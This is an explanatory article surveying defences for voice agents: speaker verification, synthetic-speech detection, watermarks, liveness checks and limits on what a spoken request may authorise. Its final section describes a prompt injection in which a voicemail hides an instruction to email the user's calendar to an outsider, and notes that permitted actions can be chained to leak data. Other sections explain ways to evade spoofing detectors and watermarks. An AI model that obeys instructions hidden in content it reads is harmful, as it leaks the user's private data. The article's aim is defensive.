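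None of these help pages gives a false acceptance rate, so a user cannot tell how much protection the feature provides. *Homebot* (2026), a research paper on a home agent, describes its optional speaker verification as a "lightweight member signal", which seems a reasonable description of the commercial features too. These features can keep a guest from accidentally hearing the owner's appointments, but Google's warning about recordings is reason enough not to let them authorise a bank transfer.

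### Shared homes, illness, noise and stored voices

Speaker verification is most useful on a shared device, but sharing also makes it harder. If a device has six enrolled users and each comparison wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, a stranger has about six chances in 10,000 of matching one of the users. Relatives are a bigger problem than strangers because relatives often sound like each other. GearBrain quotes Apple as saying that Siri might have trouble distinguishing children or people with similar voices.

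Nam and colleagues found that one version of their model mistook two different people for the same person in about 6 per cent of pairs. The figure rose to about 21 per cent when the two had similar profiles, based on features such as sex, age, region and pitch. Tests on randomly chosen pairs may therefore make verification look safer than it would be for similar speakers, such as two sisters.

A verifier can also mistakenly reject the real user. A sore throat, tiredness or a whisper can lower the similarity score, as can background noise, echo or a different microphone. Nam and colleagues point out that a conventional verifier returns only a number, which does not show whether noise or a different speaker caused a low score. An agent that could recognise a noisy recording might ask Priya to move closer and try again. The researchers' model can describe the noise, but it picked the correct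 noise level out of five only 52.7 per cent of the time.

A developer who lowers the threshold to spare people with colds also makes the check easier for impostors to pass. Some users will need another way to identify themselves in any case, because an illness or an operation can change a voice permanently. Attackers will try that method too, so it has to be at least as secure as the voice check.

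Verification also requires a company or device to store information about the user's voice. Google keeps active voice models in the user's account and on their devices, and says some places may treat these models as biometric data. Inactive models expire after 12 months. Turning Voice Match off for the whole account deletes the models and the recordings, but a device must be online to delete its copy.

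People cannot change their voice as easily as they can replace a stolen password. Storing an embedding is safer than storing a recording because the embedding leaves out the words. But generators like ZONOS3-Mini and the one Hwang and colleagues trained can turn embeddings back into speech. Different networks produce different embeddings, so a thief might first have to translate a stolen one or find the network that made it. Even so, a company should protect stored embeddings as carefully as recordings.

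## Detecting synthetic speech

A good clone of Priya's voice can pass speaker verification, so a voice agent may also need a spoofing detector. The detector doesn't need a sample of her voice because it checks whether a person or a machine produced the sound.

### How a spoofing detector works

Speech generators can leave faint traces in their output. For example, the component that produces the final waveform may cause small breaks in the timing of the sound waves or distort the resonances that a human throat and mouth would create. Developers usually train a detector on labelled examples of genuine and generated speech, rather than programming it to find particular traces.

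A common design joins two neural networks, XLS-R and AASIST. XLS-R is a general speech model trained on 436,000 hours of untranscribed recordings in many languages. It learned a great deal about how natural speech behaves by identifying hidden stretches of speech from the sound around them. It converts each fiftieth of a second of audio into a list of numbers. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reduced each list to 128 numbers and analysed about four seconds of audio at a time, which gives a grid of roughly 200 moments by 128 features.

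AASIST classifies the grid by building two graphs. The points in one represent moments in time, and the points in the other represent frequency bands or, with XLS-R, learned features. AASIST weights each link between points to combine evidence from distant parts of the grid, and it also links the two graphs to each other. It can therefore detect both a brief fault across many frequencies and a faint pattern that lasts the whole sentence. It outputs a score, usually higher for genuine speech, which the application compares with a threshold.

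Most of what the detector has learned is in XLS-R, which has at least 300 million parameters, while AASIST has about 297,000. Hong and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 1.37 per cent for AASIST alone and 0.83 per cent with XLS-R, using speech from generators that were included in the training data for both versions. The gain was much larger in the harder tests by Kurnaz and colleagues, where adding XLS-R cut the error rate for generated speech from 21–24 per cent to less than 8 per cent. Part of that gain may have arisen because XLS-R was trained partly on the audiobook collection that supplied the genuine test clips.

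A replayed recording of the real Priya contains no traces of generation, so it needs a different check.

### The ASVspoof challenges

Researchers compare detectors mainly through ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015. The organisers release labelled speech for training, then score each team's system on new clips. The 2019 edition introduced speech from neural networks, and the 2021 edition added the effects of telephone lines and compression. The fifth edition ran in 2024, and *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analyses the entries of 53 teams.

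Earlier editions used studio-quality recordings of about 100 people. The fifth used audiobook readings by almost 2,000 volunteers, each with their own microphone and room. Its main evaluation set had 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 spoofed ones, made with 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data. The attacks' builders had tuned them against sample detectors. Seven of the attacks were adversarial, meaning a filter altered the generated speech to mislead the detector, the speaker verifier or both.

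In the closed condition, teams could train only on the supplied data. In the open condition, they could also use general speech models that had learned from other recordings, as long as those recordings did not overlap with the evaluation data. The organisers' first report, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), *ASVspoof 5*, gives these results:

| System | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| RawNet2, organisers' baseline | 36.04 |
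| AASIST, organisers' baseline | 29.12 |
| Best closed entry | 8.61 |
| Best open entry | 2.59 |

Both baselines had done well in earlier editions. The best open entry averaged the scores of six detectors, which might be too slow or expensive for a voice agent that has to answer quickly.

The newest generators were not always the hardest to detect. In the closed condition, the hardest was MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech. MaryTTS was among the easiest in the open condition, where the hardest was YourTTS, a voice-cloning model from 2022. The challenge is too old to cover recent generators such as Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini.

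The neural codec EnCodec caused the most detection problems of all the codecs. It can leave traces in a genuine recording that resemble those of a speech generator. Wang and colleagues warn that neural noise reduction might have the same effect. A phone or meeting application could therefore make a real user's voice look synthetic before the agent receives it.

### Setting the threshold in advance

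The organisers no longer rank entries by equal error rate, because a product needs a threshold before the attacks arrive. They use a cost instead:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of spoofed speech accepted)

The weight of 1.9 comes from assuming that 5 per cent of clips are attacks and that accepting an attack is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip, which gives 0.95 / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1.

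The best open entry had a detection cost of 0.075 at its ideal threshold, which the organisers could find only by using the correct answers. At the threshold they had fixed beforehand, its cost was 1.00. It accepted every spoofed clip because its scores ran from 0 to 1, while the fixed threshold was about −0.64, on a scale where negative scores indicate spoofing. Converting the scores to that scale solved most of the problem. The third-placed entry had calibrated its scores and did well at both thresholds, with costs of 0.094 and 0.138. The challenge did not require calibration, but a bank that installed the winning detector without it could have had no protection against spoofed speech.

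### Failure on unfamiliar speech

After the challenge, four of the top five open teams ran the same systems on samples from other collections. The table gives the lowest and highest equal error rates among the four.

| Test collection | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1 | 25.6 |
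| ASVspoof 2021, compressed media | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians online) | 6.9 | 14.7 |

The detectors had learned from particular generators and recordings, and both changed. This drop can't be due to better generators, because the 2015 attacks were about a decade old.

More varied training data makes detectors more accurate, but they can still have high error rates on some kinds of synthetic speech. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on different combinations of the 2015, 2019 and fifth-edition data and tested it on 14 collections. Its average equal error rate fell from 20.3 per cent with the 2015 data alone to 11.0 per cent with the best combination. On Codecfake, a collection made with neural codecs, its error rate was at least 21 per cent whatever the training combination. This weakness is a particular concern because ZONOS3-Mini also produces codes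 that a neural decoder turns into sound.

Hong and colleagues found an even larger drop in performance in January 2026. Their XLS-R and AASIST detector had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on familiar generators and 24.84 per cent on eight new ones. The second test had only 326 clips, so its figure could easily be off by six or seven percentage points. Many of the generated clips came from closed systems or public demonstrations, which tend to show a generator at its best. Even so, the true rate is very unlikely to be near 1 per cent.

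Background noise raised the same detector's error rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, but training with artificial noise brought it down to 2.55 per cent. Developers can simulate noise before they release a detector, but not the output of generators that haven't been built yet.

### Shortcuts

A detector may also learn accidental patterns in how researchers prepared the training data. In the ASVspoof 2019 data, genuine and generated clips tend to have different amounts of silence around the speech. A detector can score well on this data by using the silence, but this does not help on a phone call, where an attacker can pause for as long as they like.

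In July 2026, Rubio, Bello and colleagues tested this in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, using a detector that combined XLS-R with a relative of AASIST. They added four seconds of silence to generated clips without changing the speech. The detection cost, on a scale similar to that of ASVspoof 5, rose from 0.004 to about 0.26 when the silence came first and about 0.18 when it came last. The second figure is safer evidence because the detector takes in only about four seconds of sound, so silence at the start may have pushed out some of the speech.

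Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data lowered these costs to about 0.10 and 0.03, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Rubio and colleagues also trained a detector on clips altered in several ways, including cutting out silence and adding echo, noise and compression. Added silence then had much less effect, but the cost on unaltered clips rose to 0.203, about 50 times as high as before. With silence added at the start, this detector's cost was about 0.30, slightly higher than that of the detector that relied on the shortcut. Because the training combined several changes, cutting out silence may not be the main reason for the lost accuracy.

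### Bounding the error

Test results on a few hundred clips leave some doubt about how often a detector will fail. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, published a method in March that estimates an upper limit instead. They generate many clips with one speech generator and record p, the probability that the detector gives each clip of being genuine. The detector makes a mistake when p is above 1/2. For any positive number t,

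share of mistakes ≤ average of e^(t(p − 1/2))

This holds because the expression on the right is greater than 1 for every mistake and greater than 0 for every other clip. The method tries many values of t and keeps the one that gives the lowest limit. The true average is unknown, so the researchers divide the clips into batches, take the largest batch average and raise it by a safety margin. They also calculate how likely the result is to be too low.

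| Generator | Upper limit before extra training (%) | Upper limit after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 52 | 27 |
| Silero | 50 | 6 |
| F5-TTS | 40 | 23 |
| ElevenLabs | 33 | 20 |
| Finevoice | 14 | 7 |
| Vosk | 14 | 7 |

The extra training used clips from the same generator, so the second column shows what a developer can gain once an attacker's tool is known and available.

These limits can be far above the real error rates. Suppose a detector gives 95 of 100 generated clips a 10 per cent chance of being genuine and the other five a 90 per cent chance. It is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the lowest limit the formula can produce is about 44 per cent. A low limit therefore indicates a low error rate, but a high one may mean either a poor detector or a loose estimate, as Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge. The limit also applies only to the generator, texts and settings in the sample,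 so it does not cover newer cloning models.

### Why both checks must pass

A verifier and a detector stop different attackers. A stranger speaking naturally passes the detector because the speech is genuine, and a good clone passes the verifier because it sounds like Priya. The simplest way to combine them is to accept a speaker only if they pass both checks.

In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the verifier accepted 82.7 per cent of the clones from Bert-VITS2. If a detector missed a tenth of those, and its mistakes were unrelated to the verifier's, about 8 per cent of all the clones would pass both checks. Adding the detector also makes Priya herself more likely to be turned away. If the verifier rejects her 3 per cent of the time and the detector 1 per cent, she fails about 4 per cent of the time.

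A system can also merge the two scores into one, but a plain average is risky because an excellent voice match can outweigh clear signs of generation. Kurnaz and colleagues use a formula in which the lower score counts for more:

s = −log((1 − ρ)·e^(−v) + ρ·e^(−d))

Here v is the verifier's score and d is the detector's, both calibrated so that positive values favour the real user. The weight ρ reflects the share of impostors likely to use generated speech. If a clone scores v = 6 and d = −4, the average is 1, which passes a threshold of zero, but with ρ at one half the formula gives about −3.3, which fails.

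In one comparison, replacing the average with this formula cut a combined error score, which counts rejected users, accepted strangers and accepted spoofs, from 0.721 to 0.366. The researchers then improved the result again by training the two parts together. This lowered the equal error rate for spoofed speech from 11.9 to 7.6 per cent but raised the rate for ordinary strangers from 4.2 to 8.0 per cent. A household worried mainly about visitors might prefer the earlier version.

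A merged score does not show why the system rejected someone. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, trained a single model to give separate scores for the right person, a different person and spoofed speech. An agent could use these scores to ask an unrecognised relative for a PIN but report a suspected clone. Their model reduced a combined measure of errors on SpoofCeleb, a collection based on celebrity interviews, to 0.130, from 0.238 for the better of two earlier single-model designs. It brought no improvement on ASVspoof 5.

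### The WildSpoof challenge

The WildSpoof challenge of 2026 tested combined systems on speech from everyday recordings. Some teams built speech generators, while others built verifiers that had to resist spoofing (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*).

The verifiers greatly improved on the organisers' baselines, but lost much of that gain on the final test. In *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM Tasks* (2026), Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues report a combined error score of 0.0515 on the set that teams used to track their progress, compared with 0.3821 for the best baseline. On the final set, their score was about four times as high, at 0.2163. They suspect that unfamiliar conditions caused the increase, but could not check because they did not yet have the correct answers.

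Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, using an XLS-R and AASIST detector combined with three verifiers. The detector's equal error rate was only 0.16 per cent on familiar data, but the full system's combined cost was 0.2017, and the team reports trouble on unseen datasets, including ASVspoof 5. In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare for unseen data by varying the learned features during training to imitate new generators and recording conditions.

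Results also depended on which team made the fakes. *Natural Yet Challenging to Detect* (2026) reports that one verifier's combined cost was 0.03 on one team's generated speech and 0.18 on another's. The speech with the higher cost was less similar to the target speakers, so a clone that sounds more like the victim is not necessarily harder to detect.

### False alarms

Suppose a bank's voice agent receives 100,000 genuine calls and 100 calls from attackers with cloned voices. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the clones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine calls. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 is real. If there are only ten attackers, about one in 112 is real.

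A 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also optimistic. The best ASVspoof 5 entry had an equal error rate of 2.59 per cent, at which the bank would flag 2,590 genuine callers. It would flag 15,000 at 15 per cent, a typical result on unfamiliar recordings.

ASVspoof 5 assumed that one clip in twenty was an attack, but in this example about one call in 1,000 is. If the relative penalties for the two kinds of error stay the same, the weight on wrongly rejecting genuine speech should rise from 1.9 to about 100. The bank would need a much more lenient threshold than the challenge's, so it would miss more clones.

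The false alarms would probably not be spread evenly. If they were random, a customer who called 50 times a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. In practice, a particular phone, codec or noisy office may trigger the detector repeatedly. People who speak through a speech-generating device would also be flagged repeatedly, although in their case the voice is in fact synthetic. An alarm should therefore lead to another identity check rather than end the call. At a 1 per cent rate, 1,000 customers would each face one extra step, which a bank could probably accept.

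### Watermarks

A company that generates speech can make it easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a faint signal that people should not notice but software can find. AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, uses two neural networks for this. The first takes in the speech x and produces a quiet signal w of the same length. The published recording is their sum:

y = x + w

The second network estimates how likely each sample of the recording is to contain the watermark, so it can locate a few generated words inside a longer genuine recording. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels. A company could use these labels to identify the model that produced the speech.

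Meta trained the two networks together, penalising watermarks that people could hear or that the second network missed. During training, Meta altered the watermarked sound with noise, filters and compression before the second network checked it, so that the watermark would survive ordinary editing.

Someone can also remove the watermark deliberately. A neural codec such as EnCodec may discard it along with other fine detail, and a voice converter rebuilds the sound altogether. An attacker with a copy of the detection network can also compute an adversarial perturbation that hides the watermark from it. Keeping that network private makes this harder, but then fewer voice agents can check for the watermark. Anyone with the network that adds the watermark can also mark a real person's speech and cause an agent to reject that speech.

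A watermark is strong evidence that speech is synthetic, since natural speech is unlikely to contain one by chance. Finding no watermark is very weak evidence that speech is genuine, because an attacker who runs an open cloning model can leave the watermark out. If one call in 1,000 uses generated speech, and a fifth of those calls carry a readable watermark, then finding no watermark lowers the chance that a call is synthetic only from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent.

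## Checking that a live person is speaking

Spoofing detectors and speaker verification offer little protection against a recording of the real Priya. *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a verifier had an equal error rate of 6.48 per cent for ordinary strangers and 45.44 per cent for replayed recordings, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A liveness check tests either that a living body is producing the sound or that the speaker can do something new on request. Checking for a living body can stop both cloned and replayed voices when the microphone is across a room, because both have to be played through a loudspeaker. On a phone call, an attacker can feed generated speech directly into the call without a loudspeaker, so asking the speaker to do something new is more useful.

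### Breath bursts and loudspeaker colouring

Some checks need only the sound that the device already records. When someone says a "p" or "b" close to a microphone, a puff of air causes a short burst of low-frequency noise. In *Pop Goes the Verifier*, Jamdar and Belman (2026) describe VoicePop, which finds these bursts, measures how their energy is spread across frequencies and passes the measurements to a simple classifier. Playing speech back and re-recording it makes the bursts weaker and less consistent.

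Checking for a puff of air suits a phone held near the mouth better than a smart speaker across the room, because the puff does not travel far. It is also a poor defence against generated speech, which VoicePop was not designed to detect. Jamdar and Belman rebuilt VoicePop and tested it on real and generated clips from ASVspoof 2019, and it classified 69 per cent correctly. About 90 per cent of the evaluation clips were fake, so labelling every clip fake would have scored higher. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also teach such a classifier to accept an artificial burst as a real puff of air.

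*BlowLive* (2026) uses a deliberate breath to check that the speaker is live. The user blows towards a phone for about five seconds while the phone emits an ultrasonic tone and checks for the change in frequency that movement causes.

Another clue is the way a loudspeaker colours sound. Let x be the original speech, h_source the effect of whatever produces the sound, and h_air the effect of the journey to the microphone. At each frequency, the microphone receives

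y = h_air × h_source × x

Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, found that sound from a mouth and sound from a loudspeaker differ clearly between 20 and 300 hertz. A classifier could learn to recognise loudspeakers from the microphone signal alone if the air and room always affected sound in the same way, but their effect changes when the sound source moves or the device goes into another room. The researchers rebuilt Void, an earlier check that needs one microphone, and it correctly classified 98.8 per cent of their own indoor recordings but only 84.4 per cent of a collection that included outdoor and in-car recordings. An attacker who has measured how a loudspeaker changes sound can also alter a recording in advance to cancel those changes.

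### Replay detection since 2019

The best system in the replay track of ASVspoof 2019 made very few errors, but the organisers had simulated the rooms, echoes and loudspeakers on a computer. Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, report that the best of 50 teams reached an equal error rate of 0.39 per cent, compared with 11.04 per cent for the better of two baselines. Replays through high-quality loudspeakers were the hardest to detect.

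The organisers had also hidden 540 genuine and 2,160 replayed recordings from real rooms in the test data. Their follow-up analysis, *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), suggests that the detectors were fitted too closely to the simulation or could not handle background noise.

For the 2021 edition, the organisers made all the test recordings in real rooms, and the best detector had an equal error rate of 24.25 per cent. The "genuine" speech also came from a loudspeaker, a high-quality one that stood in for a person, so the detectors had to distinguish speech played once from speech that had been played, recorded and played again. That may well be harder than distinguishing a person from a loudspeaker.

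An attacker can also play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker, which adds traces of replay but can hide the traces of generation. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone and found that replay effectively disguised fake speech as genuine. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this with a detector that judges separately whether speech is human and whether it came through a loudspeaker. On the EchoFake collection's test of unfamiliar conditions, the detector had an equal error rate of 3.05 per cent, compared with 11.86 per cent for an earlier baseline.

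The detector still misses more replayed fakes when the equipment is unfamiliar. On a new Chinese collection, a version trained on much more data recognised 97.0 per cent of replayed fakes from unfamiliar speech generators, 83.0 per cent of those from unfamiliar devices and 73.8 per cent when both were unfamiliar. The microphones were 10 to 50 cm from the loudspeakers, much closer than most people stand to a smart speaker.

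### Using a ring of microphones

Many smart speakers have several microphones in a ring, which Meng and colleagues use to cancel part of the room's effect. They model the sound at microphone k as

y_k = C · e^(−α·d_k) · s

Here s is the sound leaving the source, d_k its distance from the microphone, α the rate at which air absorbs it, and C a constant. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. C and s are the same for every microphone, so they drop out of the standard deviation:

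spread of log y_k = α × spread of d_k

If at least three microphones are evenly spaced around a ring of radius r and the speaker is far away, the spread of their distances from the speaker is about r/√2. For a radius of 5 cm, the spread is about 3.5 cm from any direction, so the measure hardly changes as Priya walks around. With only two microphones, the spread drops to zero when she stands directly in front of them, because both are the same distance from her.

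The model probably doesn't fully explain why the method works. Air absorbs almost no speech over a few centimetres, and it absorbs a given frequency equally whether a person or a loudspeaker produced it. Meng and colleagues also note that neither a mouth nor a loudspeaker is a single point, so the microphones receive slightly different sounds. Their classifier uses other features of the recordings too.

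The method dates from 2022 and was tested with 20 people and 14 playback devices. The equal error rate was 0.17 per cent, and the classifier accepted only 13 of 22,539 replays. Each loudspeaker stood where the person had stood, so direction of arrival could not have distinguished the replays from live speech. A check based on direction alone might reject sound from a television in a fixed place, but not from a phone held up where Priya usually sits.

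These results depended on training the classifier with recordings from the same users. For people it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to 93.0 per cent on average and 74.5 per cent in the worst case. Background noise of 65 decibels, which a television might produce in a kitchen, lowered accuracy to 86.3 per cent. The researchers used development boards because the separate microphone signals are hard to obtain from commercial smart speakers.

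### Comparing speech with movement

Speaking moves the jaw and vibrates the skin and bones of the head, and a wearable device can measure this. *Beyond the Voice* (Ineza, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier systems. VAuth puts a motion sensor in earbuds, glasses or a necklace and carries out a command only when the vibrations match the sound at the microphone. It was almost perfectly accurate in a test with 18 people and 30 commands. MandiPass uses an earphone to recognise the wearer by the vibrations of the jawbone, with an equal error rate below 3 per cent among 34 people.

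In their October 2025 study, Ineza and colleagues measured mouth movement with three motion sensors fixed to the straps of a helmet, one under the chin and two against the cheeks. They held conversations with 43 students. Thirty-two sat, 11 walked along a corridor, and 11 climbed stairs. Each participant returned at least a day later for a second session, which the researchers used for testing.

The best classifier had a median equal error rate of 1 per cent or less in every condition, and the chin sensor alone worked about as well as all three sensors together. But three of the 32 seated participants had error rates above 30 per cent, which the median does not reflect. The researchers could not explain these high rates.

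The system makes a decision every 2.5 seconds, or 120 times in a five-minute call. The typical user, with an error rate of 1 per cent, would cause about one false alarm per call, while each of those three users would cause at least 36. Ineza and colleagues therefore suggest warning the other party instead of ending the call.

They also tried to forge the movements from video of five participants, at six levels of quality, and the classifier rejected every forgery. Video gives only a rough estimate of depth, and in this test it captured at most 60 frames per second, while the sensors took 100 readings per second. The result is encouraging, but five people is a small sample, and a model trained on paired speech and movement might produce better forgeries.

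The study assumed that the attacker had a perfect voice clone but did not test one. It also checked only whether the movements were the user's, not whether they matched the words. If Priya were chatting to a colleague while a loudspeaker played a cloned command, her jaw would be moving in its usual way and the command could pass. VAuth's comparison is better suited to that attack.

### Tasks that voice converters handle badly

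A phone call carries no movement data, but an agent can ask the caller to do something. Asking for a random sentence is not enough, because an attacker using live voice conversion can say it. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) asked people to speak in ways that voice converters might fail to reproduce, because the converters learn mainly from ordinary speech.

The researchers tried 20 tasks, including whispering, singing, clapping and talking over music. One hundred people, half using phones and half using computers, recorded 18,600 clips. The researchers then used FreeVC, an open voice converter, to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99, which produced 1.6 million fakes.

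Software gave each clip a score for degradation:

degradation = [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)] / 3

C is 1 if the clip performs the task and 0 if it doesn't, W is the share of word information lost, and R is an estimate of sound quality out of 5. Suppose a converter turns a whisper into a normal voice, with C = 1, W = 0.2 and R = 4. The score is (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.47. The machine labels any clip with a score above 0.25 as fake.

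A genuine caller who fails to perform the task scores at least 0.33, so the machine labels that caller fake too. This could happen to people with speech impediments, for whom Mittal and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold. The risk of rejecting genuine callers also rules out awkward tasks. Judges accepted only 43 per cent of the recordings in which people were meant to hold their noses.

The researchers kept ten tasks. In the table, the machine's score is how often it ranks a fake as more degraded than a genuine clip (guessing would score 50). The other columns give accuracy on a smaller set of clips, half genuine and half especially convincing fakes.

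| Task | Machine's ranking score (%) | People alone (%) | People shown the machine's verdict (%) | Person or machine, whichever is more confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary speech) | 56 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 88.4 |
| Keeping the mouth still | 85 | 58.8 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| Cupping the mouth | 97 | 84.9 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| Whispering | 92 | 69.6 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Speaking softly | 71 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 66.5 |
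| Speaking in a high pitch | 86 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| Using foreign words | 97 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 85.4 |
| Showing emotion | 82 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| Talking over another voice | 90 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Talking over instrumental music | 98 | 89.2 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| Talking over a song | 85 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.1 |

Overall, people were right 72.6 per cent of the time alone and 79.4 per cent after learning the machine's result. They changed their minds in 45.4 per cent of cases where they were wrong and the machine was right, and in 29.8 per cent of cases where they were right and the machine was wrong.

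When whichever was more confident, the person or the machine, made the decision, accuracy rose to 84.5 per cent, with people making 56 per cent of the decisions. The machine alone was slightly more accurate, at 87.7 per cent, but Mittal and colleagues value the combination because it keeps staff in control of the call. A voice agent that works without staff would have to rely on the machine's result.

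The first row of the table is puzzling because the machine could barely rank ordinary speech, yet the combined method classified 88.4 per cent of it correctly, a higher share than for six of the ten tasks. The combined figures are therefore weaker evidence that the tasks helped than the machine's ranking scores, which averaged 88.7 per cent across the ten tasks.

PITCH also doesn't compare voices, because Mittal and colleagues wanted a check that works without a stored sample. An attacker could therefore pass by turning off the voice converter during the task and answering in their own voice. A person might notice the change of voice, but less easily in a whisper, which has little pitch. A speaker verifier could compare the answer with the rest of the call, but whispering makes verifiers less reliable too.

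### Newer converters

A task that defeats one voice converter may not defeat another. Mittal and colleagues found that six of the nine tasks in D-CAPTCHA, a similar system from 2023, were ineffective against the voice converter FreeVC. A follow-up, *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), attacked the system with adversarial perturbations and then trained it to resist them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the PITCH experiment with recent converters such as X-VC. The nearest evidence comes from *WhispSynth* (2026), which tested converting normal speech into whispers, a different task from preserving an attacker's own whisper. The converter Seed-VC kept the speaker's voice recognisable and the words clear, but its whispers were weak. The same paper presents a generator built for whispered speech, so whispering may not remain a reliable test for long.

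Some converters are also faster than X-VC. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports delays under 100 milliseconds. It also describes a fraudulent video call that used live voice conversion, after which the victim made 15 money transfers.

### Smart speakers and telephones

A smart speaker has no sensor on the user's body and is usually too far away to detect breath bursts. Its ring of microphones is the most practical source of evidence, because the user doesn't have to do anything. The maker would need to test this check on the actual product, in noisy rooms and with people who had not supplied training recordings.

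A telephone line removes much of this evidence. It normally carries one channel, so the differences between microphones are lost. Many lines sample sound 8,000 times a second, so they carry nothing above 4,000 hertz, where He and colleagues found some of the clearest differences between loudspeakers. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) reports that calls can also alter sound through automatic volume control, echo cancellation and repairs for lost data. Volume control might also cancel the effect of a task such as speaking softly. Call platforms do not disclose all their processing, so *RTCFake* (2026) sent 600 hours of speech through real platforms to train and test detectors.

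Tasks can still work on a call, but they take time. A PITCH task takes about six seconds, and most participants said they were willing to do it, though they were paid volunteers rather than customers in a hurry. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would spend two minutes whispering or cupping their mouth. Errors would annoy them more than the delay. If the machine's 12.3 per cent error rate applied equally to genuine callers, a bank would wrongly flag 12,300 of every 100,000 genuine calls. A task therefore makes more sense before a large transfer than before every request.

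### Why a live bystander passes

A test that reliably detected loudspeakers would have blocked the commands from the San Diego broadcast and the Burger King advertisement, and those the Echo gave itself. It would not stop a visitor who walks into Priya's kitchen and orders groceries, because the visitor has a moving jaw, breathes on the microphone and can whisper on request. The test shows that a live person is speaking, but not who that person is, who they are talking to or whether they have permission.

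Wearables can be an exception because they test whether the sound comes from the wearer's own body. For *AuthGlass*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built smart glasses with 16 microphones and recorded 42 people. A voice from the wearer's mouth spreads around the frame differently from a voice elsewhere in the room, so the glasses can reject a live bystander as well as a loudspeaker. The liveness check was more than 96 per cent accurate. A thief wearing the glasses would still pass it, so the glasses would also need to check the wearer's identity.

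## Limiting what a spoken request can authorise

Suppose every check works, and a voice agent knows that Priya herself is speaking to it live. It has recognised her, but it must still decide whether her spoken request is enough to authorise a particular action.

Recognising Priya's voice doesn't stop her agent from carrying out a stranger's instruction. Suppose she asks it to summarise a voicemail in which the caller has hidden an instruction to email her calendar to an outside address. Her request is genuine, so it would pass speaker verification, spoofing detection and a liveness check. If the agent also follows the hidden instruction, it sends the email from her account with her permissions.

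Wang and colleagues call the missing question one of instruction authority, meaning whether content from a known source may influence what the agent does. The voicemail should determine what the summary contains, but not what the agent does with Priya's email. An agent can apply this rule only if it tracks where each instruction came from, which language models do unreliably. A limit on the action itself is a useful fallback because it still applies when the agent has lost track of the source.

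### Matching the evidence to the action

The table shows one reasonable set of rules for Priya's agent.

| Request | Harm if Priya didn't want it | Evidence needed | Who could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light | Slight and easy to undo | None | Anyone within earshot, or a television |
| Read the calendar aloud | A visitor learns her plans | Recognised voice | A relative who sounds like her, a recording or a clone |
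| Email a file | A stranger keeps a private document | Confirmation on her phone's screen, showing the file and the recipient | Someone holding her unlocked phone, or someone who tricks her into tapping |
| Send money | A loss that may be permanent | A separate credential, such as a PIN typed into her phone after she has seen the payee and amount | Someone with both her phone and her PIN, or a fraudster who persuades her to pay |

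In the voicemail example, the hidden instruction might get the agent to look up the calendar, since Priya's recognised voice opened the session. But sending the email requires a tap on her phone, which the attacker cannot touch, and the screen shows her an address she doesn't know.

An extra step is worth taking when the loss it prevents is greater than the trouble it causes. Let p be the chance that a request is an attack, r the share of attacks that the step stops, L the loss from a successful attack and c the cost of the step to the user. The agent should ask when

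p × r × L > c

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and asking for confirmation stops 90 per cent of attacks. Each confirmation takes the user five seconds, worth about 3 cents at $20 an hour. For a $5,000 transfer, confirmation prevents an average loss of 45 cents per request, so the agent should ask. For a light whose misuse costs 10 cents, it prevents an average loss of about a thousandth of a cent, so the agent should not ask. The difference is probably larger in practice, because attackers target transfers more than lights. Asking too often also makes confirmation less effective, since people who approve twenty harmless requests a day stop paying attention to them.

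The details of a request can matter more than its type. It is much safer for Priya to email a file to herself than to a new address, and a smart-home system that controls lights may also open windows. Wang and colleagues stress that permission to control home devices should depend on context. Turning on a heater might be fine when someone is in the room but not when the house is empty. Two acceptable actions can also be harmful together. If the agent may read the calendar and send short messages without asking, an attacker can use the messages to send out the calendar's contents.

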